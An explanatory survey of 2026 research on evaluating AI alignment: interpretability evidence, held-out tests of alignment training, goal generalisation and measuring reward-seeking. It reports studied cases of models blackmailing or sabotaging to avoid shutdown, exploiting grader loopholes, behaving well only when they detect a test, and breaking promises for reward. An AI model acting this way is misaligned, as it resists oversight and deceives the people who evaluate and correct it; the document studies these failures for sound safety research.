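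Suppose one model adds up the numbers in its written reasoning, while another computes the answer directly from the question and writes reasoning it doesn't use. If a detector only rewords sentences, neither model's answer changes, so the detector can't tell them apart, even with more rewording or a larger detector. Changing a number in the written reasoning would distinguish them, because only the first model's answer would change accordingly. Activation patching has the same limitation if the evaluator patches only a fixed set of places.

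Mohammad and colleagues conclude that detectors need a wider range of interventions or access to internal states, but access alone brought no clear advantage in their experiments. Their own detector, which reads internal states, scored 0.64 on a combined measure of reliability and a simple ensemble of detectors scored 0.62, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the disagreement between verdicts came from the random seed used in sampling.

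Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, want researchers to state which inference each kind of evidence supports. Finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it, as probing studies have found. Hu and colleagues add that showing a component matters doesn't show what it does. In zebra finches, for example, briefly silencing one brain region stops singing at once, but the birds recover after the region is permanently destroyed. The brief silencing disrupts other circuits, so its effect doesn't show what the region itself does. In neural networks, later components can likewise partly compensate when a researcher removes an attention head.

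Knowing what each part does is not enough to show how the parts depend on one another. In mice preparing a movement, activity in one half of a motor area recovered after researchers briefly silenced that half, but it did not recover in time when they silenced both halves. Comparing the two results showed that each half can restore the other's activity, which neither experiment would have shown alone.

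Hu and colleagues also treat the level of explanation as a hypothesis to test. A researcher who finds a meaningful neuron should check whether the other neurons can still perform the computation without it. Explanations can also take forms other than circuits. Barez and colleagues mention work from the 1990s that described recurrent networks as finite-state machines. These principles don't specify how much evidence is enough, but they make it easier to see when researchers claim more than their experiments support.

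### Sound circuits that are not in control

A network can contain the intended mechanism and still produce its answer in another way. In Llama-3.1-8B, researchers found 28 neurons that help with both ordinary addition and questions about months and weekdays. To find the month eight months after June, the model computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a general circuit like this supports trust in new cases only if the model uses it in those cases and it determines the output.

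A circuit that implements the intended mechanism may stay inactive on some inputs, or it may be active but outweighed by other circuits. The second can happen when language models judge syllogisms. One circuit evaluates the logical form correctly, but others respond to whether the statements sound plausible, and they can make the model reject a valid argument with absurd premises. In a study of balancing parentheses, researchers raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100% by amplifying reliable mechanisms that the model already had.

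A model can also make errors because a sound circuit receives bad input. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the turns of Manhattan taxi rides. Its mistakes implied impossible streets, and they concluded that it had not learned the true map. Beckmann and colleagues later recovered an accurate map from the same model's activations. They traced the errors to a separate mechanism that locates the taxi on the map. This mechanism became unreliable on detours and on trips longer than those in training.

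Queloz and Beckmann also warn against the opposite mistake, which they call the localization fallacy. If researchers find a sound circuit for a task and it is inactive on some new inputs, they can't conclude that the model is using a shortcut there, because the model may have another sound circuit. An evaluator therefore has to measure which mechanisms are active on the inputs of interest and how changing each one affects the answer. In an alignment evaluation, finding a mechanism that promotes honesty would not be enough if another mechanism could override it on inputs that suggest nobody is watching.

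### Evaluating the developers' understanding

In 2023 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that safety evaluations should test how well developers understand their models. He thought behavioral tests worked reasonably well for capabilities but worried about using them for alignment, because a deceptive model could try to pass. A commenter explained the difference in terms of fine-tuning, and Hubinger largely agreed. Training a model on an ability it is hiding pushes it to stop hiding that ability, but a model that merely acts aligned already scores as well as an aligned one, so training doesn't correct it.

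The proposal would require developers to show that they know what kind of model their training produced and why. This requirement would become stricter as models grew more capable, and behavioral tests would continue alongside it. Hubinger acknowledged that nobody knew how to demonstrate such understanding. He considered several starting points, including auditing games, predicting a model's behavior, and fixing a behavior by removing training data instead of adding more. He thought none of them was sufficient as it stood.

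One candidate discussed for filling this gap was causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by replacing the activations it treats as irrelevant and checking that the model still behaves the same way. Hubinger objected that a developer could pass by declaring the whole model relevant to everything. A commenter replied that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, was experimenting with a version that partly addressed this. Another participant pointed out that developers could hardly afford to retrain a near-frontier model without some of its data. Hubinger agreed that actually retraining the model would be too expensive, but hoped for a good approximation.

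Other commenters raised more basic objections. One worried that developers would optimize for the test of understanding, which would then stop measuring understanding. Another argued that science can refute a theory but never prove one, so no developer could prove that they understand a model. A third noted that a theory's predictions can also fail outside the conditions in which researchers tested it. The last two objections are reasons not to demand certainty, but they are compatible with a graded standard, in which an explanation becomes more credible by surviving serious attempts to refute it.

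By 2026 developers had adopted the proposal only in part. Queloz and Beckmann report that leading labs increasingly include internal evidence in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models. This evidence identifies features and circuits and shows that changing them alters the model's behavior in predictable ways. It doesn't test whether the developers understand why training produced the model they got, and Queloz and Beckmann describe certifying that sound circuits govern a model as a future possibility. The auditing games described earlier don't test developers' understanding of their own models either. In November 2026 Hu and colleagues still saw no general logic for moving from interpretability results to claims about mechanisms. An evaluation of developers' understanding would need such a logic to decide who passes.

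## Held-out tests of alignment training

In most alignment training, developers fine-tune a model on conversations in which an assistant behaves well, hoping that it learns the values behind the examples. They can't yet read those values reliably from the network's internals, so they judge the result mainly by how the model behaves in situations the examples didn't cover. How strongly a pass suggests that the model learned the intended values depends on what else it could have learned from the examples and on how closely the test resembles the training.

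### The same examples, two different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on chat transcripts expressing preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences fit two values equally well, favoring affordable things and favoring things associated with America, but they could also be only a matter of taste.

The researchers wrote two specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for American culture. From each specification, they generated a varied collection of documents discussing it and trained one copy of the language model Llama 3.1-8B on that collection. This is a form of synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on generated documents to instill a belief or a body of knowledge. They then gave both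 copies the same fine-tuning on the cheese transcripts.

The model trained on the affordability documents generalized to preferring cheaper items in fields such as art, transportation and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. A held-out test on cheeses that fit both explanations could not have distinguished the models, however many it included.

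Models trained on the documents and general instructions, but not on the cheese transcripts, showed the values less strongly in new fields. The transcripts therefore strengthened whichever value the documents had supplied, although the transcripts themselves favored neither value.

The models' preferences extended to art and politics, so they had learned more than which cheeses to prefer. It is reasonable to say that they learned the intended values if that only means a general tendency to prefer cheap or American things. The evidence for anything more specific is weaker, because the researchers tested each value in its own set of fields. A choice between an expensive American guitar and a cheap imported one would show whether each model follows its own specification, because the two values favor different guitars.

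### From conversations to agents

Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In their test, the model handles a company's email and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning examples were single question-and-answer exchanges, so the test differs from them in format and length. The model also has to find the harmful option itself, and turning it down means accepting replacement.

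The table gives the average misalignment rates. The comparison method fine-tunes the model on the same kind of conversation with written reasoning included. This follows the first stage of an existing technique called deliberative alignment.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

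The advantage depends on the amount of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues varied it from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach a comparable result, not counting the documents themselves. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written reasoning caught up at the largest dataset sizes, where both methods scored close to zero. Two models may still have learned different things, but this test can't distinguish them if both score near zero.

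A misalignment rate measures only what models do, so the researchers also analyzed the models' reasoning. They compared three specifications with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules of about the same length as the explanations. Both additions reduced misalignment, but the explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reasoning was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, it was 6%, 2% and 0%. These rates are closer to evidence about motives than the misalignment rate is, to the extent that the written reasoning reflects how the model decides.

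### Training close to the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training data that resembled a test with data that didn't. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, and the researchers wanted a fix that would also work in other situations. They retrained Claude Sonnet 4, whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. They then measured the average misalignment rate over three staged dilemmas, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

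The researchers first trained the model on scenarios with the same structure as the test, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Claude generated the scenarios, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to act unethically. Training on these transcripts reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%.

The next version of the training transcripts was generated with added instructions, such as to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans, which were deleted before training. The assistant still declined the unethical option, but it now tended to discuss its values instead of simply ignoring the option. Training on these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set cut it to about 1%.

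The last dataset was much further from the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defenses should be able to act without human approval. The assistant discusses the risks but declines to recommend a number, because the people responsible for the grid should decide. The assistant itself has nothing at stake and takes no action.

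| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Imitations of the test, right action only | 30 million | 15% |
| Imitations of the test, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched a set of imitations 28 times its size, but the resulting models differed on a separate audit, an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment that covers a wider range of misbehavior. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of imitations.

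Bayes' rule explains why the same 1% is better evidence for one model than for the other. Suppose a developer suspects that a model has learned only a narrow habit from its training data. If the data imitate the test, the habit might be to decline the bait in staged dilemmas. A model with that habit passes about as often as one with the intended values, so a pass barely changes the odds. If the data consist of advice, the habit is to give users careful ethical advice. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model with only this habit would pass the agent test 20% of the time and a model with the intended values would pass 95% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds in favor of the intended values by 4.75.

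Training on data similar to the test also makes the test less useful as a warning. Anthropic had learned of a wider problem from the blackmail rate, but after such training the rate would be low whether or not that problem remained. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training sensible for narrow faults where the tested behavior is the whole problem, such as a weakness to a specific jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training).

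The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance from the test. Claude also rewrote each response in the advice data to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the advice data reduced misalignment only to 19%. Using distant scenarios therefore achieved little by itself, and the factor of 28 also reflects better responses.

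Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on imitations of the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on the imitations. So a released model can score near zero on the test and still have a wider problem. The comparison is weaker evidence about the cause, because these models also differed in many other parts of their training. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5 also often recognized that it was being tested, which could explain its low scores.

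The advice model's explanations fit the intended values. Before the training, the model typically explained blackmail by calling it an "ethical gray area" and putting the goal of serving American interests first. Afterwards, it went through five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic principles, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate company decision. But a model that had only learned to write out ethical considerations before acting might produce the same text, and writing it might then lead the model to the right choice. Tasks where the model must act without explaining itself could help distinguish these possibilities.

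### Teaching values through documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The stories did not target blackmail or the other staged dilemmas. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The researchers had a reason to expect stories to help. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chat, and they think that in unfamiliar settings the model behaved as its pretraining data, including science fiction, suggested an AI would. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research much less often when the AI in the scenario was named "Claude" than when it had another name. If the model's values had fully governed its behavior, the name would not have affected how often it sabotaged the research.

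A model might also memorize the constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better factual recall of the constitution also did better on open-ended questions about values and on the blackmail test. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, which could have improved all three scores separately. Another result suggests that the models had only partly adopted the constitution. A model that held these values as its own should give the same answer whether it is asked what Claude thinks or what it thinks itself, but the models' answers differed, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

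The benefits of training on the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. That is encouraging if the training taught something good, but goals that developers don't want can last too.

### Goals left over from earlier training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young studied how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's goals. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in small mazes, where each object had a color and a shape. Twelve agents learned to seek one kind of object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 also went through a second stage with its own goal. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The 24 kinds of test object, some with colors or shapes the agents had never trained on, made 276 pairs.

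As with the coin-collecting agent, the training was consistent with more than one goal. An agent that learns to reach red diamonds might be seeking anything red or any diamond. The agent trained on red crosses mainly pursued crosses, while the one trained on red diamonds mainly pursued red things.

After two stages of training, the agents still valued features of their first goal. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which each color and shape has a value for the agent, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the sum reaches a target. For a simplified example, let every value start at 0, let the target be 2, and let training raise both features equally. After training on red crosses, an agent has

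red = 1, cross = 1, diamond = 0.

If it then trains on red diamonds, the new goal already has a value of 1 because of its color. Training adds only 0.5 to each feature, which gives

red = 1.5, cross = 1, diamond = 0.5.

This agent seeks red diamonds as strongly as its training requires, but it prefers a black cross to a black diamond. An agent trained only on red diamonds would value red and diamond at 1 each and would choose the black diamond. A held-out test with red diamonds in new mazes would not distinguish the two agents. In the full model, some features can also gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another.

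Brown and Young checked whether the agents' choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. They gave each object a score for each agent, with

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score_A − score_B))).

They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.7% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. This average covers nearly 300 agents, including 190 that were also trained in mazes with a second, unrewarded object.

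The 89.7% figure is based on an agent's other choices, so it doesn't show that developers could predict goals from a training history. The model of rising values, which does predict goals from a training history, identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% under a second count that excludes cases where the agent reached neither object. These figures are for the data used to fit the model, though it fitted new training histories almost as well. By the first count, a version that ignored the order of the stages reached 87.1% and one that used only the last stage reached 77.3%, so the earlier stage mattered a good deal. Its position mattered less on average, although reversing the order could change an agent's preferences significantly when the two goals shared a color or shape.

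High consistency shows that the agents had goals, but not that those goals were the intended ones. An agent that still seeks crosses after its training has switched to diamonds can be perfectly consistent. The experiments used one network design, simple mazes and at most two training stages, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. The cheese experiment gives some reason to think the general lesson carries over, because there too, what models learned from the same last stage depended on their earlier training.

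### How far from training a test should be

A held-out test needs to differ enough from the training data that a model with only a narrow habit would fail it. But if the test involves a different problem, a model may fail it even though the training worked. The held-out tests in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* therefore kept the cause of each failure the same while changing the scenario, domain or format. For example, lying under pressure is a different problem from following an instruction to lie, so a test of the second reveals little about a fix for the first.

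In that study, AI agents proposed training methods and tried to raise a model's scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure, without seeing the held-out benchmark. Their best-scoring method improved the held-out result for all ten failures. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize, so passing the held-out test also depended on using varied benchmarks to guide the training.

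A held-out test becomes less independent once developers use it to make choices. The researchers used held-out scores to pick among the leading methods, and a method picked for its high score may owe part of that score to luck. They therefore treated the benchmark as a validation set and ran a final test with Petri, an automated auditor that invents new scenarios. They did not use Petri to select methods, and the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every type of failure and conversation length.

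In a later experiment, the same researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 try to raise the Petri score. It spent about 60 hours developing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the Petri score was the target, the 65% is weaker evidence of generalization than the earlier Petri results.

Trying to score well can also lead developers to make training data more like a test. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that the AI agents proposed, and ten of those involved training data that copied a benchmark's format. Developers can also make training data resemble a test without meaning to cheat. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied instructions to chat-based training, and scores on the staged dilemmas improved faster. This is a sensible way to cover more situations,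 but it also makes the training more like the agent test, so passing that test rules out somewhat fewer other explanations.

The advice data are far from the blackmail test in format and in the assistant's role but close to it in ethical content, so no single scale captures the distance between them. It is more useful to ask which rival mechanism each change from training to test would expose. Training on cheese and testing on art exposes a model that has learned only a list of cheeses, and training on advice and testing on actions exposes one that gives good advice but acts badly. Neither change would expose a model that behaves well only because it expects someone to be watching.

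A developer can also run several tests, changing first the scenario, then the domain, then the format, and note where the improvement stops. For example, if a model improves on new blackmail scenarios but not on sabotage, it has probably learned something specific to blackmail. The developer should first check that the model's blackmail and sabotage had the same cause.

### Broad gains and poor generalization

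In June 2026, OpenAI published evidence that alignment training can generalize widely. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues generated realistic conversations designed to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 fields. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded responses that showed the traits. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations not used in training. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and scores on three evaluations were significantly worse.

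In another version, all the added conversations were about health. That model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, including tests of deception and of cheating in code. On impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that this transfer initially surprised them.

To test whether the conversations alone explained the gains, they trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. That model showed no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits improved results on seven of them. They also checked whether more frequent refusals explained the gains. The model rewarded for the traits refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, but it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when they counted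 only cases where neither model refused.

A model might also behave better only on prompts that look like tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real conversations with users, and the new model did better on 14 of those. The average gain on the 16 was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The gain may have been smaller on real conversations because they left less room for improvement, or because some of the benefit depends on artificial prompts.

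Resistance to later pressure gives some evidence of how deeply the training changed the model. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the new model's score only from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to be a careful adviser helped both models about equally. The new model also kept more of its good behavior after further training on bad medical advice, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that the traits caused the difference.

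Together, these results are good evidence of wider good behavior but weaker evidence of the intended values, because a model that had learned to give whatever answers its grader rewards could show many of the same gains. Jagadeesh and colleagues also question how different their evaluations are from the training data. Tests of deception, cheating in code and truthfulness look different but may all depend on one tendency toward honesty. They consider this part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits influence many kinds of aligned behavior.

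Their measurements support that hypothesis only modestly. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between pairs of alignment evaluations was 0.107. That is above chance but weak, so a model's result on one evaluation is a poor predictor of its result on another.

Anthropic's December *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less optimistic. It reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update sets out research priorities and is not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't refute OpenAI's measurements. But it does draw on experience with failures outside tests, since Lindsey's team has helped investigate incidents of unwanted behavior by AI models, including exploits directed at real people and computer systems.

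The two accounts concern different models and training methods, and both could be right. OpenAI measured whether scores rose, but a model's scores can rise on most evaluations while it still behaves badly in many situations. The health-trained model's score on impossible coding tasks nearly tripled but reached only 0.40. A developer who wants to know where a model still fails needs the result of each evaluation separately, including the few on which its score fell.

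## Testing models that respond to their grader

Alignment training, including OpenAI's training on traits, may also teach a model to aim for high scores from its grader. A grader is anything that scores a model's output, such as a reward model during training, a scoring program in an evaluation, or a monitor that watches a deployed model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader internally and acts on its beliefs about what will score well.

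A reward-seeking model would change its behavior if it came to believe that the scoring had changed. This definition covers a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. A model can earn high reward without being reward-seeking. The coin-collecting agent earned its reward by going right, which required no representation of its grader. The tendency can also vary by setting. A model might reason about graders when it writes code that unit tests will check, but not in ordinary conversation.

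### Why good scores do not separate the two motives

Suppose developers want honest answers and the grader rewards honesty. An aligned model answers honestly because the developers want it to, and a reward-seeking model does so because the grader rewards it. Their answers match as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior and the reward-seeking model correctly predicts what the grader rewards. Training then can't favor the aligned model, because both models earn the same reward.

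A model that seeks reward will do the right thing on any example that the grader scores correctly. This rules out the usual remedy for a shortcut, which is to add training examples on which it fails, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in some training levels.

Passing a test can even be slight evidence against the intended motive. Suppose an aligned model passes 95% of the time, because it sometimes misjudges what the evaluators count as right, and a reward-seeking model that is good at guessing their criteria passes 98%. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is aligned rather than reward-seeking by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97.

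The two motives lead to different behavior when the grader rewards something other than what people want. A shorter account of the same research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives a simple example. The researchers asked a model for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often models do this.

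### What behavior can and cannot identify

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats the problem as one of statistical identifiability, meaning whether the available data could ever single out one hypothesis. A hypothesis θ describes how a model behaves in every possible interaction. Under θ, the model chooses an action a according to a policy π_θ(a | h, z), where h is the history of the interaction so far and z is any other information the model has. An evaluation E is a finite procedure that records behavior, and P_θ is the probability distribution of its results under θ. The evaluation can verify θ only if no other hypothesis θ′ gives the same distribution, P_θ′ = P_θ.

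A model is evaluation-aware in this framework if its behavior depends on a signal that carries some information about the evaluation. The signal may be as simple as the style of the prompts. The dependence may be strategic, or the model may have overfitted to features that tests share. Santos-Grueiro's result applies to both cases because they look the same during the test.

If a model's policy can depend on a signal that it is being tested, good behavior in a finite test shows only that the model is one of a set that behave well under the tested conditions, some of which may be misaligned. For any aligned policy π, there can be a second policy that copies π when the signal indicates a test and does something else otherwise. If every test item carries the signal, the two policies produce the same results with the same probabilities. Adding more items doesn't help, because they carry the signal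 too.

This argument needs three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees only behavior, and only a finite amount of it.
- The model has access to a signal that is correlated with the evaluation.
- The range of possible models includes some that act on that signal.

An evaluator can undermine the second assumption by making the signal unreliable. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it fails to notice a test, which happens 5% of the time. Over 100 independent tests, it has a more than 99% chance of misbehaving at least once. A more cautious model, which misbehaves only when it sees clear signs of real use, could still pass all 100.

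Under Santos-Grueiro's result, behavioral tests can still find failures and measure how well a model complies under specified conditions. The result also leaves open whether evidence from inside the network could separate the remaining hypotheses. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model to comply when a prompt carried explicit signs of evaluation and to behave differently without them. This demonstration shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current models are deceptive.

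*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training a model doesn't guarantee that it will be honest, even if its developers never make a mistake in scoring its answers. The paper defines honesty as accurately reporting one's own beliefs.

The main example is a model that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The developers can check its answers about things the reports measure, such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but they have no measurement of sunshine. If asked about sunshine, an honest model would give its own best guess. A model that had learned to simulate the evaluators would give the answer they would judge to be true. The two models agree on every question that the developers can score correctly, but they can disagree about sunshine if the honest model has noticed a pattern in the measurements that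 people would miss.

The theorem covers any training strategy that doesn't favor one "robustly capable" agent over another, where a robustly capable agent performs optimally on the training objective under every change to its environment. Such a strategy may return the simulator of the evaluators instead of the honest agent, even if every evaluation during training was correct. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. A real training process may favor honesty, but the developers would need some reason beyond the scores to believe this.

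### Steady scores while shortcuts spread

Real graders make mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit those mistakes without any visible loss of performance. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models in four environments, each with a deliberate loophole. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. They behaved safely only in situations that looked like tests, claimed too often that their answers were correct, copied text to raise an automatic score, or changed an exposed score field.

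In some cases, the shortcut became more common while the models' ordinary task scores stayed the same or improved, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the problem. Some shortcuts carried over to other environments to a limited extent. Others passed to a student model when the researchers fine-tuned it on a teacher's outputs. In several cases, shortcuts learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than those learned from a teacher.

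The study shows that a steady score is weak evidence that a model hasn't found a loophole. The researchers built the loopholes themselves, so we can't infer from their results how common such flaws are in commercial training.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If an aligned model and a reward-seeking one behave the same whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a tester can try to tell them apart by making the model believe that the grader rewards something else. The simplest way is to say so in the prompt, for example by stating that the grader rewards one coding style but the user prefers another.

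Højmark and colleagues give two reasons to distrust this method. The model may not believe the statement, or it may recognize the stated conflict as a test and do what it thinks the testers want to see. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users because it thought graders would reward that. A tester who saw only its final choice would have mistaken its reward-seeking for loyalty to the users.

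When Højmark and colleagues tried the method, it could detect reward-seeking but could not reliably measure how much of it a model had. The measurements depended on which part of the prompt described the conflict, and they did not increase during a training run in which the researchers expected an increase. Counting the missing increase against the method is partly circular, because it judges the method by whether it gives the expected answer. The dependence on where the conflict appears is a problem whatever the true level of reward-seeking is.

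The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through synthetic documents, the technique Li and colleagues used to teach values. Changing a single belief still leaves the model's motive ambiguous. Suppose a model reads documents saying that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact Python syntax for building lists, and then starts to use them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users also like list comprehensions.

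This second explanation, belief transfer, made early experiments hard to interpret. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was then given documents about a fictional European Union law that required list comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, so it used list comprehensions in its code. Models trained to please different parties changed their behavior by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the size of the change couldn't be used to tell whom a model was trying to please.

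The solution was to teach two opposing preferences at once and then reverse them in a second copy of the model. The first copy learns that the grader G prefers a feature f and that another party D, such as the developer, prefers its opposite, ¬f. The second copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy's outputs show feature f, the grader gap is

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

The table shows the gap for four imaginary models.

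| Model | Rate of f when the grader prefers f | Rate of f when the developer prefers f | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the grader | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Always follows the developer | 0% | 100% | −100 |
| Ignores both, likes f | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Follows each half the time | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Subtracting one rate from the other removes the effect of any tendency toward f that the model already had. But a gap of zero can mean that the model ignores both parties or gives them equal weight.

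Rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds:

Δ = ln( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − ln( R₂ / (1 − R₂) ),

where R₁ and R₂ are the two rates above. On this scale, a change from 50% to 90% counts as much as one from 90% to 98.8%, because each multiplies the odds by 9.

The tests used three features of Python code that have no right answer: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors or stops. Documents such as news articles and internal memos described what each of four parties rewards: OpenAI's grader, OpenAI's leadership, users of language models, and, as a control, the fictional EU law. Each belief had about 4,600 documents, matched in total length across the parties. The documents never described how AI models behave, because a model could otherwise imitate the behavior it had read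 about.

### The o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are versions of the model saved partway through training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every feature, pair of parties and direction, then examined the copies' coding style on 14 kinds of task.

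On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python exercises, but the gap between grader and user probably shrank on a task that combined coding with an ethical dilemma.

Another test replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to finish a coding task that required a certain tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it could finish only by breaking its promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

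| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint did what it believed the grader wanted in 87% of cases under one belief and 91% under the other, compared with 40% and 76% for the early checkpoint. Switching the belief changed the log-odds of a given response by about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one. The items were the same in both conditions and only the model's beliefs differed, so those beliefs account for the differences in its responses.

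Before reading the documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewards finishing, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. Learning that the grader rewards honesty lowered the rate to 9%. A developer who saw only this result might have concluded that the model valued honesty. In a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to a regulator, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

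The late checkpoint may have a larger gap simply because it remembered the documents' claims more readily, since it mentioned them more often in its written reasoning. To check this, Højmark and colleagues recalculated the coding-style gaps using only answers whose reasoning recalled the claims correctly. The average gap still grew, but on each of ten tasks, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers qualified, so the check rests on few answers.

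The written reasoning also shows a weakness in the contrast itself. On the four coding tasks where the researchers measured this, the checkpoints almost never mentioned anyone's preferences except the grader's, which they mentioned far more often. They usually knew the other party's preference when asked directly, but a model that recalls only the grader's preference while coding might still assume that the user shares it. The second belief was meant to prevent that transfer. This explanation doesn't fit one transcript from the promise test, in which the late checkpoint recalled both preferences, described its own plan as deception, and went ahead because of how it expected to be graded.

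### Checking the method on models with known dispositions

As with the auditing exercises, checking the method requires models whose motives are known. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three kinds of task, it did so for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models, but the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader.

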